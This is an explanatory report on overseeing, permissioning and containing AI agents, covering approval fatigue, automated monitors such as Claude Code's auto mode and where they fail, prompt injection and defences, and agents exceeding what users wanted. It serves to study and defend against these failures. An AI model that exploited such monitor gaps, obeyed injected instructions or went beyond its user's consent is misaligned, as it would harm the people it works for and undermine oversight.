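| Open environment | No central authority | Agents verify each other or don't trust each other | It negotiates online with an agent whose owner it can't identify |

Under singular governance, the company can stop both agents and read both logs. Errors can still occur, for example if the purchasing agent misreads a price and the invoice agent treats it as confirmed, but the company can find and correct them itself.

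In a federation, the company loses some of that power. If a supplier's agent sends the same invoice under two numbers, the company can stop its own agent but can't inspect the supplier's. The company depends on the marketplace to keep shared records, settle the dispute and perhaps expel the supplier. The participants' interests also differ, since the supplier gains if the company's agent overpays.

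In an open environment, there may be nobody to complain to about an agent that cheats. The agent can also disappear and return under another name, so a bad reputation may not deter it. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations either tightly restrict what their agents can do there or help to build common standards and public systems for identifying agents. The second option requires many organisations to cooperate.

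These tiers are independent of the five configurations. A fully local agent can buy things from strangers on the open internet, and its operator then controls every part of the agent but has no control over the sellers. A hosted agent may work entirely within one company.

Most organisations were still in the first tier in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found two kinds of agent in common use. Internal agents, such as coding assistants, did work that employees or automated tests could check. Customer-facing agents had narrow jobs and strict limits. Companies rarely connected agents from different departments on purpose, though these agents sometimes interacted through a shared calendar or document.

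Reid and colleagues write that an organisation enters a higher tier by choosing to operate there. But they report that consumers' own agents, such as OpenClaw, have begun to use companies' customer services. A company might set up a simple agent to answer questions about refunds, assuming it will talk to people. If a customer sends an agent instead, the two agents may share no rules, and the company may not realise that it has entered an open environment.

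## How human oversight differs between kinds of agent

Being able to stop an agent is of little use if nobody notices in time that it has gone wrong. People can oversee an agent before, during or after its work. The best mix of these depends on what the agent can do and how soon its mistakes become permanent.

### Five forms of oversight

*Limits set beforehand* are restrictions on what the agent may do, set before anyone gives it a task. The company with the invoices could have the harness reject any payment above €1,000. This works at any hour and takes up nobody's time, but someone has to foresee the problem. The limit wouldn't stop a fraudster who sends ten invoices for €900 each.

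*Approval* means that a person must agree before the agent acts. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, describe two ways to trigger it. A *checkpoint* is a fixed pause, for example before every payment, however confident the model seems. With *escalation*, the agent decides when to ask, for example because two totals disagree. Escalation interrupts people less often, but it fails when the model is wrong and shows no sign of doubt, as can happen when an agent misreads an invoice.

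*Live watching* means that someone follows the agent's actions as they happen and can step in. It suits slow, visible work such as filling in a web form, where a clerk might notice the wrong supplier's name before the agent submits the form. The person watching must stay for the whole task, and many agents act faster than a person can read.

Stopping an agent prevents further damage but doesn't repair the damage already done. It can also leave work half done. If the agent has marked a bill as paid but not yet sent the money, someone has to notice the missing payment before the supplier complains.

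In *review afterwards*, a reviewer uses the logs to find mistakes and their causes. Nobody is waiting for an answer, so the reviewer can be thorough or check a random sample. This is enough for a misfiled invoice but too late for a transfer that the bank can't recover.

### Matching oversight to the agent

With a text-only system, the main form of oversight is the reader's check of each draft, and a stop button adds very little.

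Safin and Balta argue that the more an action-taking agent works alone, the fewer chances people have to correct it, so the less it should be able to change. An agent that scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard can run with little approval, since it can't alter any official record. An agent that writes case notes can save them as pending so that a caseworker can amend them. But if an agent submits final documents or makes payments, an official should approve them first. This is a design argument with worked examples from the public sector, and nobody has tested it in an experiment. It does show that approval and reversibility are separate safeguards, since a manager's approval doesn't make a payment easier to recover.

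Specialised agents are easier to oversee because their deployers know most of the steps in advance. A company can put a checkpoint at the step where its invoice agent makes a payment. A general-purpose agent's tasks can range from tidying a spreadsheet to writing to a customer, so its deployer has to rely on broader rules, such as asking before anything leaves the company, and on escalation for cases the rules don't cover.

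The deployment configuration determines who can do all this.

| Configuration | Who can set limits beforehand | Who can approve or watch |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted consumer agent | Provider, and the user within the provider's settings | User |
| Organisation's cloud agent | Organisation | Employees it assigns |
| Agent in a vendor's product | Vendor, and the customer within the vendor's settings | Customer's staff, if the product allows it |
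| Hybrid agent | User or organisation, through the harness | Whoever is at the machine |
| Fully local agent | Operator | Operator |

Review afterwards depends on who holds the logs.

### The 2025 AI Agent Index

The 2025 AI Agent Index compares the oversight that commercial products offer. Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 pieces of information about each of 30 products as of 31 December 2025, including its price and any emergency stop. They relied on public documents and corrections from developers, and they opened accounts and tried demonstrations where they could. They didn't test how the agents behave, so an entry that lists a stop button doesn't show how well the button works.

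Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Gaps were most serious for safety, evaluation and social impact, where 135 of 240 fields were empty. An empty field may only mean that a company keeps the information private. They gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but received substantive comments on only four products.

The Index leaves out products that serve a single field, such as legal analysis, so it mostly describes general-purpose agents, including Claude Code. The products fall into three types according to how people use them. The autonomy levels come from Feng and colleagues and range from 1, where the user directs every step, to 5, where the user only observes.

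| Product type | Number of products | How people use it | Typical autonomy level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | They make requests in a conversation | 1–3 |
| Browser | 5 | They hand over tasks on websites or a device's screen | 4–5 |
| Enterprise | 13 | They build agents for business processes | 1–2 while building, 3–5 once the agent runs |

Some products fall outside the typical range. For example, Claude Code counts as a chat product but reaches level 4 when its user turns on automatic approval.

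Few products ask for approval at every step. Staufer and colleagues found three command-line agents that ask before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands. Four browser agents ask only at high-risk steps, such as logging in or paying. Five products have a "watch mode", in which the user supervises critical actions as they happen.

Ten products show a detailed record of the agent's actions and reasoning, and six show only a summary of the reasoning. For many enterprise products, the public documents don't make clear whether customers can monitor individual runs. This matters most for agents that start by themselves when an email arrives, because nobody is watching when they start.

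Twenty products have a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four have agents that run autonomously with no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. On some enterprise platforms, a company's only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. If one agent started sending odd emails, the company would also have to shut down the agents that answer customers and pay bills, so its staff might hesitate for too long.

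### ChatGPT Agent, Comet and Breeze

Staufer and colleagues examine one product of each type more closely.

| | ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | Comet (Perplexity) | Breeze (HubSpot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Chat | Browser | Enterprise |
| Autonomy level | 2–4 | 4–5 | 1–3 during design, 5 with automatic triggers |
| Approval | Before sensitive steps, such as checkout | None found | On by default, but automatically triggered agents can run without it |
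| Stopping | At any time | At any time | No documented way |
| Public safety evidence | Safety report on the agent itself | No agent-specific evaluation found | Outside security test, without published methods or results |

ChatGPT Agent offered the most ways to intervene. According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, users could take over the browser, do part of the task themselves and hand control back. But they also used the same chat window to ask ordinary questions, so they might not have realised that a request would lead to real actions.

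In a business, different people held these powers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page explains that a workspace owner decided which employees could use the agent, while the employee using it answered its requests for confirmation. An auditor could read the conversations in the company's compliance logs, but the logs did not record the agent's individual actions, such as which buttons it clicked.

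The Index is less clear about Comet. The paper describes it as having no way for the user to get involved during a task, but the AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry notes that the user can pause or stop it at any time. Both can be roughly right if the user can halt the agent but not redirect it. In that case, a user who saw Comet choosing the wrong flight could stop it but would have to start again with better instructions.

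The finding that Comet doesn't ask for approval was probably out of date by the cutoff. ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant* reports that in November 2025 Perplexity added permission requests before logins and purchases. AlternativeTo's *Perplexity Comet Assistant adds advanced multitasking and user permission controls* (2025) says that once the user approves a kind of interaction, Comet remembers the choice for the rest of the task. This saves clicks, but a user who allows Comet to fill in one form may also have allowed it to fill in other forms during the same task.

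Breeze shifts most oversight to the design stage. An employee who sets up an agent decides whether its actions need approval, which tools it gets and what triggers it. If the employee makes a poor choice, the agent may repeat a mistake for weeks before anyone reads the records.

### What has changed since the cutoff

OpenAI has withdrawn ChatGPT Agent and now directs people to ChatGPT Work, which can also use a browser in the cloud. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT Work still asks for confirmation before actions that are hard to undo or that create a financial or legal commitment. It also asks before using a website, but users can let ChatGPT check each site itself instead. They can also set it never to ask about sites, though OpenAI discourages this.

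Taking over from the agent can be harder than the help pages suggest. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer describes being asked to take control of the browser and finding the interface frozen. This is one person's experience with a new feature, but an index based on documents can't detect this kind of failure.

Breeze seems to have changed little. Adversa AI's *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks* reports that automatically triggered agents still run without approval for each run, and that customers can't stop an individual agent while it is running. One Breeze agent sends sales emails by itself once an administrator has set it up. Adversa AI sells AI security, so it has a commercial reason to stress such risks, but its account matches what Staufer and colleagues found.

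The largest change is to Claude Code, which at the cutoff asked users by default before it edited files or ran commands. Since August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have used "auto mode", in which a separate model checks the riskier actions and the user is asked to approve very few. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change with data showing that manual approval had been working badly.

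### Why approval weakens with volume

Suppose the invoice agent takes 1,000 actions a day, most of them small, such as looking up an order or updating the ledger. If the clerk spends 20 seconds approving each one, she needs

1,000 × 20 seconds = 20,000 seconds ≈ 5.6 hours

That is most of her working day, and the agent has to wait whenever she goes to lunch. If she reviews only the riskiest 5%, she needs

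50 × 20 seconds = 1,000 seconds ≈ 17 minutes

The second approach depends on how accurately the software ranks actions by risk. If ten of the 1,000 actions are harmful and the software puts nine of them in the riskiest 5%, the tenth goes ahead without anyone seeing it.

The clerk's attention is also limited. When nearly every request is harmless, people get used to clicking "approve". Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests. This figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most commands were probably safe. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they were willing to object when they had a single, meaningful decision to make.

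Many users avoided permission requests. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands through automatically, often broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic also paid for an experiment in which 1,053 professional testers used Claude Code in a test environment without knowing what the study was measuring. At one point in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

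These numbers probably understate how well a careful engineer would do, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose if something went wrong. Anthropic also had a product to promote. Still, low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline during a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

The results can be combined with the clerk's workload. If the sorting places a share s of harmful actions in the pile she reviews, and she catches a share c of those, then

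share of harmful actions caught = s × c

If she reviewed all 1,000 actions, s would be 1. At the testers' rates, c would be about 17% for the first 50 actions and 5% for the other 950, or 5.6% on average. If she reviewed only the riskiest 50 and s were 0.9, she would catch about 15% of the harmful actions. Selective review would catch more than full review as long as the sorting found more than a third of the harmful actions. She might also be more alert than the testers, because nearly one in five of the actions she reviewed would be harmful. But even 15% is far too low to rely on approval alone.

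### How users approve and interrupt in practice

Anthropic's earlier study of Claude Code found that experienced users were about twice as likely as new ones to approve everything automatically, but also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic cautions that manual approval was the default at the time, so part of the difference may come from users who had always wanted the agent to act more independently but took a while to find the setting.

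Among Anthropic employees, interventions fell from 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). Over the same months, Claude Code's success rate on the employees' hardest tasks doubled. This is consistent with the finding about experienced users, which compares people with different amounts of practice and counts interruptions per turn. A better agent may need less help overall, while experienced users get better at noticing when it needs some.

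Neither number measures whether people intervened at the right moments. A user who interrupts twice to change a button's colour but misses the deletion of a database has intervened more often than one who interrupts once to stop the deletion. To measure oversight properly, researchers would need to know how many harmful actions people let through, as in the experiment with the testers.

### Automated monitors

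An obvious response to these results is to let software check most actions. In auto mode, Claude Code's harness allows harmless actions, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, without further checks. It sends riskier actions to a second model, which checks for anything destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. If the second model blocks an action, the agent tries a safer way to continue or asks the user.

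Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed action but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but wrong justification can't influence it. The monitor also doesn't read the web pages and files the agent has read, so a prompt injection hidden in them can't reach it directly.

A monitor can block actions it should allow or miss actions it should block. In Anthropic's early tests, a fast first check wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, which would have annoyed many users enough to switch it off. A slower second check of the blocked actions reduced this to 0.4%, but also let through more actions that should have stayed blocked. In 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the share the monitor missed rose from 6.6% to 17%.

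The later version did much better than the 1,053 human testers, blocking 89% of the same commands. It missed 116, and the testers caught only six of those. If Claude Code had required approval from both the monitor and a tester, it would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than with the monitor alone.

Evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic used a model to grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

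Monitors leave several problems unsolved, and the hardest may be judging whether the user consented. Anthropic found that when the monitor made a mistake, it had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. If the clerk tells the invoice agent to "clear the backlog", she may want it to pay only the undisputed bills or to settle the disputed ones too. The monitor has to guess which she meant, and it may guess the same way the agent did.

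However, because the monitor doesn't see the results of earlier tool calls, it may be unable to tell whether the model took an account number from the company's ledger or made it up. A monitor that looks for dangerous commands also won't catch an ordinary mistake, such as paying €4,200 on an order for €3,800. The company would need a separate check that compares invoices with orders, which conventional software can do well.

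Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after the monitor blocks the agent three times in a row, or 20 times in a session. By then the agent may have worked alone for hours, and the user has to judge a difficult action without having followed what led to it. If the agent is running where it can't ask anyone, the harness ends the run instead.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. OpenAI also combines automated and human checks. According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, software reviews every call ChatGPT makes to a website's tools, but the user must confirm just before ChatGPT sends any sensitive information, even if they have already approved the website or the task.

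Users of OpenAI's Dots make more of their decisions at the start. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users write rules about what a dot may do on its own, and a separate check runs before it acts. This approach suits an agent that works while its user is asleep, but it depends on the user writing good rules for situations that haven't happened yet.

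The clerk overseeing the invoice agent would probably make best use of her time by focusing on a few decisions she understands well. She could approve the week's payment plan on Monday, confirm any change to a supplier's bank account and check a random sample of completed payments on Friday. The sample would matter even if the monitor never raised an alarm, because it would be one of the few ways to discover what the monitor had missed.

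## What each kind of agent is permitted to do

People and monitors catch some harmful actions, but permissions determine which actions an agent can take. A *permission* authorises an agent to read, change or spend something, and other systems usually enforce it through credentials and tool settings. If the invoice agent has no permission to change a supplier's account number, nobody has to check whether it has changed one by mistake.

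The usual rule for granting permissions is *least privilege*, which the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. Every program and user should have only the access that the job requires. The invoice agent needs to read invoices and orders and to pay suppliers who are already in the ledger, but it doesn't need the payroll files.

Least privilege can be a nuisance. When a supplier moves to a new bank, the agent can't update the ledger, so the clerk has to do it. After a few months of these interruptions, her manager may be tempted to give the agent access to everything. Someone therefore has to know the job well enough to set sensible limits and revise them when the job changes.

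### A permission decision, step by step

Suppose the agent has matched the €4,200 invoice to an order, and its next step is to pay.

1. The model produces a request that gives the action, the supplier, the amount and the account number.
2. Software outside the model identifies the agent from its credential and looks up whose authority it is using.
3. The software compares the request with the task. If the company started this run only to answer suppliers' questions, the agent has no reason to pay anyone.
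4. The software allows the request, refuses it or holds it for a person.
5. Just before sending the payment, it checks that the permission is still valid.
6. It logs the request, the decision, who or what made the decision, and the result.

Majid distinguishes standing permission from approval of a single action. The company might let the agent pay bills of up to €5,000 without asking, but require a manager's approval for larger ones. That approval covers only the exact payment the manager saw, so the agent needs a new one if it then changes the account number. The check in step 5 matters most when a request has been waiting, for example when a manager approves a payment on Friday for the following Monday and the company cancels the agent's access over the weekend.

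Some approval steps don't make the agent wait for a person's decision. *Azure Human Approvals* (Bertram, 2026) describes three teams that say a person must approve their agent's actions. One team's system posts a message with buttons, but no process waits for the answer. Another accepts a yes-or-no value that the calling software fills in itself. Only the third stops before the tool call and resumes when an identified person has decided.

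Automatic rules can also fail to restrict an agent. Majid notes that Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for running agents, can either block calls that break a company's rules or only log them. Logging is useful for trying out a new rule, but if the company forgets to switch on blocking, payments that break the rule will still go through.

### The user's login or the agent's own credential

The simplest way for a company to connect an agent to a bank is to give the agent a clerk's username and password, but the bank then can't tell the agent from the clerk. The company can instead give the agent its own identity and a credential that covers one task and soon expires.

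| | Clerk's full login | Agent's own narrow, short-lived credential |
|---|---|---|
| What can the agent do? | Anything the clerk can do | Only what the task requires |
| How long does access last? | Until someone changes the password or blocks the login | Until the task ends or the credential expires |
| Whose name is in the bank's log? | The clerk's | The agent's, ideally with the person it is working for |
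| How can the company withdraw access? | Change the password, which also interrupts the clerk's work | Cancel the agent's credential |

In an October 2026 post, Nadim Abdo, who runs Microsoft's identity and network access business, argued for giving agents separate identities. *The Insider Problem* (Brown, 2026) quotes his rule that an agent "should begin with no authority" and receive only what the approved task needs. His example is an expenses agent, which has to read claims, check them against company policy and approve routine ones, but doesn't need every permission of the employee responsible for it.

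Brown points out that someone could still trick this agent into approving a false claim. The narrow credential limits the damage, because the agent can't access the payroll. Microsoft also sells software for managing agents' identities, so it benefits if companies take the advice, but the advice is sound and much older than the products.

A short credential lifetime helps mainly against theft. If a credential expires after ten minutes, a thief who copies it can use it for ten minutes at most, whereas a stolen password might work for months. A short lifetime does little against an agent that someone has manipulated during the task, because the agent can make a payment in a second, before the credential expires.

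An agent's own credential can also be too broad. Suppose a company gives one assistant access to every department's files and lets all employees use it. A trainee could then ask the assistant for the directors' salaries, which the trainee isn't allowed to see. The system should therefore allow only what both the user's and the agent's permissions cover.

### Fixed lists, changing tasks and open-ended tools

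A specialised agent can have a fixed list of allowed actions, and the system can refuse everything else. The agents that run electricity grid studies through 21 approved functions work roughly like this. The invoice agent might be allowed only to read invoices, read orders, message the clerk and pay suppliers. Limits on how each action can be used matter as much as the list. A payment function that accepts any account number is far more dangerous than one that can only pay accounts already in the ledger.

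A single list of permissions for a general-purpose agent would have to cover every task it might get. An office assistant that books a trip on Monday needs access to a calendar and a payment card with a limit of €600. On Tuesday, it summarises complaints from staff, so it needs access to a confidential folder but not the card or the ability to send email outside the company. If nobody withdraws permissions when each task ends, the assistant will still have all of them at the end of the week.

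It is unclear who should decide which permissions each task requires. If the model decides, a manipulated agent can request more than it needs, but leaving the decision to users gives them more approvals to handle, which people already do badly. As a compromise, the company could define permissions in advance for common tasks, such as "book travel", and have a person decide only when a task doesn't fit any of them.

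Browsers and shells make lists of permitted actions hard to write. In a browser, checking a balance and making a transfer are both sequences of clicks, so a rule that allows the bank's website allows both. Similarly, a company might let a coding agent run a project's tests from a shell without asking. Because the agent can also edit the tests, this rule lets it run almost any program it can write.

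According to Majid, Claude Code checks each tool call against rules that allow the call, forbid it or require Claude Code to ask the user. Both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can also run commands in a sandbox, which limits what the commands can reach even when a rule allows too much. A company can often replace an agent's web browser with a connector that offers only a few functions, such as reading a balance.

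A text-only system needs no write access, but its read access still matters. If it can read the personnel files, it can repeat their contents to anyone who asks.

An organisation that runs an agent such as OpenClaw on its own computers has to set these permissions itself. It is also responsible for the computer, the plugins and the agent's stored data, as Microsoft's *running openclaw safely* (2026) explains. Microsoft also recommends assuming that any agent able to browse outside content and install extensions will eventually process something malicious.

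### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. Developers can label the parts and train the model to treat them differently, but this doesn't guarantee that it will. If a supplier's invoice contains a sentence addressed to the agent, the model may treat it as an instruction from the company.

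Credentials don't solve this problem, because a manipulated invoice agent is still the company's own agent and its valid credential passes every identity check. The bank can refuse the payment only if it breaks some other rule.

In 2025, the programmer Simon Willison described a particularly dangerous combination, which he called the "lethal trifecta". An agent has it if it can

- read private data;
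- encounter content that an outsider could have written; and
- send data to the outside.

If an invoice agent can read the ledger, open suppliers' emails and reply to them, a fraudster's email could lead it to send back a list of customers and their bank details. Without access to the ledger, the agent would have little worth stealing. If it never opened outside material, the fraudster would have no way to instruct it. If it couldn't send anything out, the list would stay inside the company.

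The last condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because web searches and automatically loaded images can also carry data out. People can create the combination by accident. Someone might connect an assistant to their email in March, a customer database in May and a web browser in June, and each connection might look reasonable by itself.

The combination only concerns data theft. An agent that opens suppliers' emails and can make payments could still lose the company's money without reading anything private.

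Specialised agents have an advantage here, because a company can often remove one of the three abilities without making the agent useless. It could also split the work between two agents. One would read the emails and pass on only an amount, a date and an invoice number, and the other would use these to search the ledger without seeing the emails. A fraudster could still supply a false amount, but couldn't easily fit an instruction into a field that accepts only numbers. A general-purpose assistant is harder to split up, because people want it for tasks that combine email, private files and the web.

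#### How well defences work

Defences against prompt injection can prevent an agent from finishing legitimate work, so tests need to measure both how often attacks succeed and how often the agent completes its tasks. *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, gives agents ordinary tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and workplace messaging, and places injected instructions in the material they read. Attacks succeeded about half the time against an undefended GPT-4o agent. Adding a separate injection detector reduced this to about 8%. But when there was no attack, the agent completed about 41% of its tasks with the detector, compared with 69% without it.

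Even 8% is high if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds would be

1 − 0.92²⁰ ≈ 81%

A later design, CaMeL, uses permissions instead of a detector. One model plans the work from the user's request alone. Another model reads outside material but has no tools. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks actions that break the rules, such as sending a confidential file to an address the user never approved. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The guarantee covers only what the rules cover, and someone has to write the rules. The design also works badly when the plan depends on outside material, as when a user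 asks an agent to "do whatever this email says".

Success rates from a fixed set of attacks can be very misleading. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against attempts to make a model break its own rules. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the originally reported rate for most of them was near zero. Current models may resist attacks better than the older ones used in these three studies, but withholding a permission protects a company even if the model falls for a new attack.

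### Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft sells a site reliability engineering (SRE) agent that investigates faults in systems on Azure, its cloud platform, and can repair them. SRE is the work of keeping online services running. The agent can run code and change live systems, so a mistake could cause an outage.

Microsoft's *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026) describes what the company learned from running an agent for a year. Microsoft already used narrow permissions, short-lived credentials and human approval. But it argues that if people have to approve every meaningful action, "the human is still operating the system one click at a time". It still considers approval right for irreversible actions with serious consequences. For other actions, it moved control from the model to the *runtime*, the software and computers around the model.

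Microsoft assumes that the agent will eventually do something wrong, either through its own error or because it read a manipulated log entry. Even internal logs can contain prompt injections, because they often record text that outsiders typed into a website. Telling the model to behave well doesn't guarantee that it will. Controls that the agent can access are also unreliable, because it might switch them off.

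According to Microsoft's *Security Overview*, a separate identity service issues a short-lived token for each of the agent's tool calls. A network proxy between the agent's tools and the services they contact adds the token to the request, and the system discards the token afterwards. The code that runs the tool never handles the token, so an attacker who takes control of that code can't copy it, although they might still misuse whatever the current call permits.

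An agent's permissions can still be broader than some parts of its work require. *Getting started with Azure SRE agent and some success stories* (msandbu, 2026) explains that an agent has its own identity in Azure, which it shares with the sub-agents that handle parts of its work. Customers can set a sub-agent either to ask for review or to act autonomously. Suppose one sub-agent only reads logs and another restarts servers. If their shared identity can restart servers, something else has to stop the log reader from doing so.

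Moving control into the runtime also makes flaws in the runtime more serious. daily.dev's *Azure SRE Agent flaw lets outsiders silently eavesdrop on enterprise cloud operations* describes a weakness that let users from other organisations watch the agent's live activity, including its commands and some credentials. The service confirmed a visitor's identity by checking for a valid Microsoft account, but it didn't check whether the visitor belonged to the customer's organisation and so was allowed access.

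Forkast reports another flaw, which could have let an attacker gain permissions they should not have had. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers had no update to install, but they still had to check which permissions their agents held. Microsoft's design still seems better than relying on the model to behave well, because engineers can find and repair a missing check in ordinary software far more reliably than they can repair a model's judgement.

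### JPMorgan's refusal

On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, said it would not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or act in them. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, called such agents "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan" (Hong, 2026, *'You don't want rogue agents'*). A month earlier, Meta had launched Muse, which can give people financial advice.

JPMorgan still allows agents some access to customers' data through *open banking*, in which customers authorise the bank to share their account data through an approved connection instead of handing over their password. An agent might therefore be able to see that a bill is due but not pay it.

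The case against sharing passwords with agents is strong. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that large US banks have found agents inside customers' accounts, generally with the customer's permission and login. Many banks can't tell whether the customer asked for what an agent does there. One executive said it was also hard to tell an authorised agent from one that had gained access without permission. The evidence comes largely from unnamed sources, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank hadn't seen rogue agents on its platforms. But the difficulty is to be expected, because a correct password doesn't show who entered it or what the customer authorised.

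The banks also have a lot of money at stake. According to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026), JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost $47 billion a year, close to half of the three banks' combined earnings. US checking accounts pay 0.1% on average, while some other accounts pay 3.3% to 5%. A customer with $10,000 in a typical checking account earns $10 a year and could earn $400 at 4%. Many people never get around to moving their money to a better-paying account, but an agent could do it for them overnight.

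JPMorgan is testing its own agent, Smart Cash, which is meant to move customers' money automatically between checking accounts and brokerage products that earn more, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026). So the bank doesn't object to all agents moving money. It has a legitimate reason to treat its own agent differently, because it can test and monitor that agent in ways it can't test Muse, but its agent is also much less likely than Muse to recommend a competitor.

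Security is a good reason to refuse agents full logins, but a weaker reason to refuse them all narrower access. Hong reports that the German bank Scalable Capital lets customers connect ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to their investments. The assistants can analyse a portfolio and place trades that the customer approves, but they can't make payments or withdraw money. In the US, the broker Charles Schwab blocks unauthorised logins by agents but is planning its own connector. The connector would let outside models read balances and investment research but not transfer money, according to a Chinese news report, 财联社's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限，戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (2026). Yang's *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts* reports that some smaller US banks are going further than the large ones and giving agents access to accounts.

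A narrow credential for payments would also be technically possible. A customer could let an agent pay three named companies up to $200 a month each, and the bank could enforce those limits whatever the agent requested. It may be harder to settle who pays when something goes wrong within the limits. Dimon has warned that customers who let an outside agent into their accounts are responsible for that choice, 财联社 reports. According to Albu, Bank of America is keeping its restrictions while it works out who is liable for payments an AI authorises, and it wants a person to approve any money leaving an account.

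Hong reports that Meta is working with Sierra, a company that makes customer service agents, on a standard called Poppy for personal agents to identify themselves to businesses and get the customer's permission. If banks adopted it, they could at least tell an agent from its owner, but they would still have to decide whether to let the agent move deposits to a competitor.

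## How agents are contained

*Containment* limits what an agent can reach or damage even when its permissions are too generous or it tries to get around them. It differs from enforcing a permission, which is what a bank does when it refuses a payment because the agent lacks authority. Suppose the invoice agent isn't allowed to read the payroll files but finds a payroll manager's password in an old email. The payroll server will accept the password, but the agent can't use it if its machine has no network connection to that server.

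Some controls both define what an agent is allowed to do and limit the harm it can cause. A daily payment limit at the bank, for example, sets how much the agent may spend and caps the loss if something goes wrong. The limit only works as containment if the agent can't raise it itself.

### Five methods

An *isolated machine*, or sandbox, keeps the agent's work away from the company's other computers. It may be a container, which shares the core of its host's operating system, or a virtual machine, which runs its own operating system and is usually harder to get out of. If the invoice agent opens an infected attachment or deletes every file it can find, the company can discard the sandbox and start another. But the agent's results have to leave the sandbox eventually. If the agent writes a faulty script and the clerk runs it on the company's file server, the sandbox doesn't protect the server.

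*Restricted network access* determines which other computers the agent can contact. The strictest version is no connection, but many agents need to reach a few addresses, such as the ledger and the bank. Limiting an agent to a list of approved addresses can stop it from sending customers' details to a stranger's website or reading a web page that contains a prompt injection, but doesn't prevent harm through an address on the list. For example, an agent that can use the company's mail server can email anyone, unless the mail server has limits of its own.

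*Spending and rate limits* cap how much an agent can do before someone notices. Suppose the invoice agent starts paying a fraudster at 6 pm on Friday and nobody notices until 8 am on Monday, 62 hours later. If it can make ten payments an hour of up to €1,000 each, then

maximum loss = €1,000 × 10 × 62 = €620,000

A budget of €15,000 per calendar day would reduce this to €60,000, since the 62 hours span four days. Such limits don't prevent the first wrong payment. They also help only with harm that grows with the number of actions, so they wouldn't stop a single email from leaking the whole customer list. A company with 50 agents also needs a combined limit, because the individual limits add up to €750,000 a day.

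An agent can also work on a *copy of live data*. It could reconcile a copy of the ledger overnight, and the clerk could review the changes in the morning before accepting them. If the agent has deleted half the suppliers, the real ledger is intact. However, the copy holds the same confidential information, so a leak does just as much harm. The copy also goes out of date, so the agent may not see that someone cancelled an order an hour ago. And if the copied ledger is still connected to the real mail system, suppliers will get real payment reminders.

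*Rollback* restores an earlier state from a backup or a version history. It works well for deleted or misfiled records, as long as the agent can't delete the backups too. The company loses whatever its staff entered after the backup, and it can't roll back anyone else's systems. If the agent pays 40 bills and the company restores yesterday's ledger, the ledger shows the bills as unpaid even though the money is gone, and the agent may pay them again.

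None of these methods can undo the effects of text that someone has already read. The company can delete its own copy of a misleading email, but it can't delete the supplier's copy or reverse a decision the supplier made because of it. Containment therefore does little to make a chatbot safer when its main risk is giving bad advice. An agent that sends messages is slightly easier to contain, because the company can restrict whom it writes to or hold each message for an hour before sending it.

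### Who builds the boundary and who can check it

The deployment configuration largely determines who can use these methods. Checking a boundary requires access to the machine, because the tester has to try to cross it, for example by opening a forbidden file from inside the sandbox.

| Configuration | Who can build the boundary | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted consumer agent | Provider; the user only chooses which accounts to connect | Provider |
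| Organisation's cloud agent | Organisation | Organisation |
| Agent in a vendor's product | Vendor; the customer only limits what it connects | Vendor, or an auditor it admits |
| Hybrid agent | User or organisation, often with a sandbox that comes with the harness | Whoever administers the machine |
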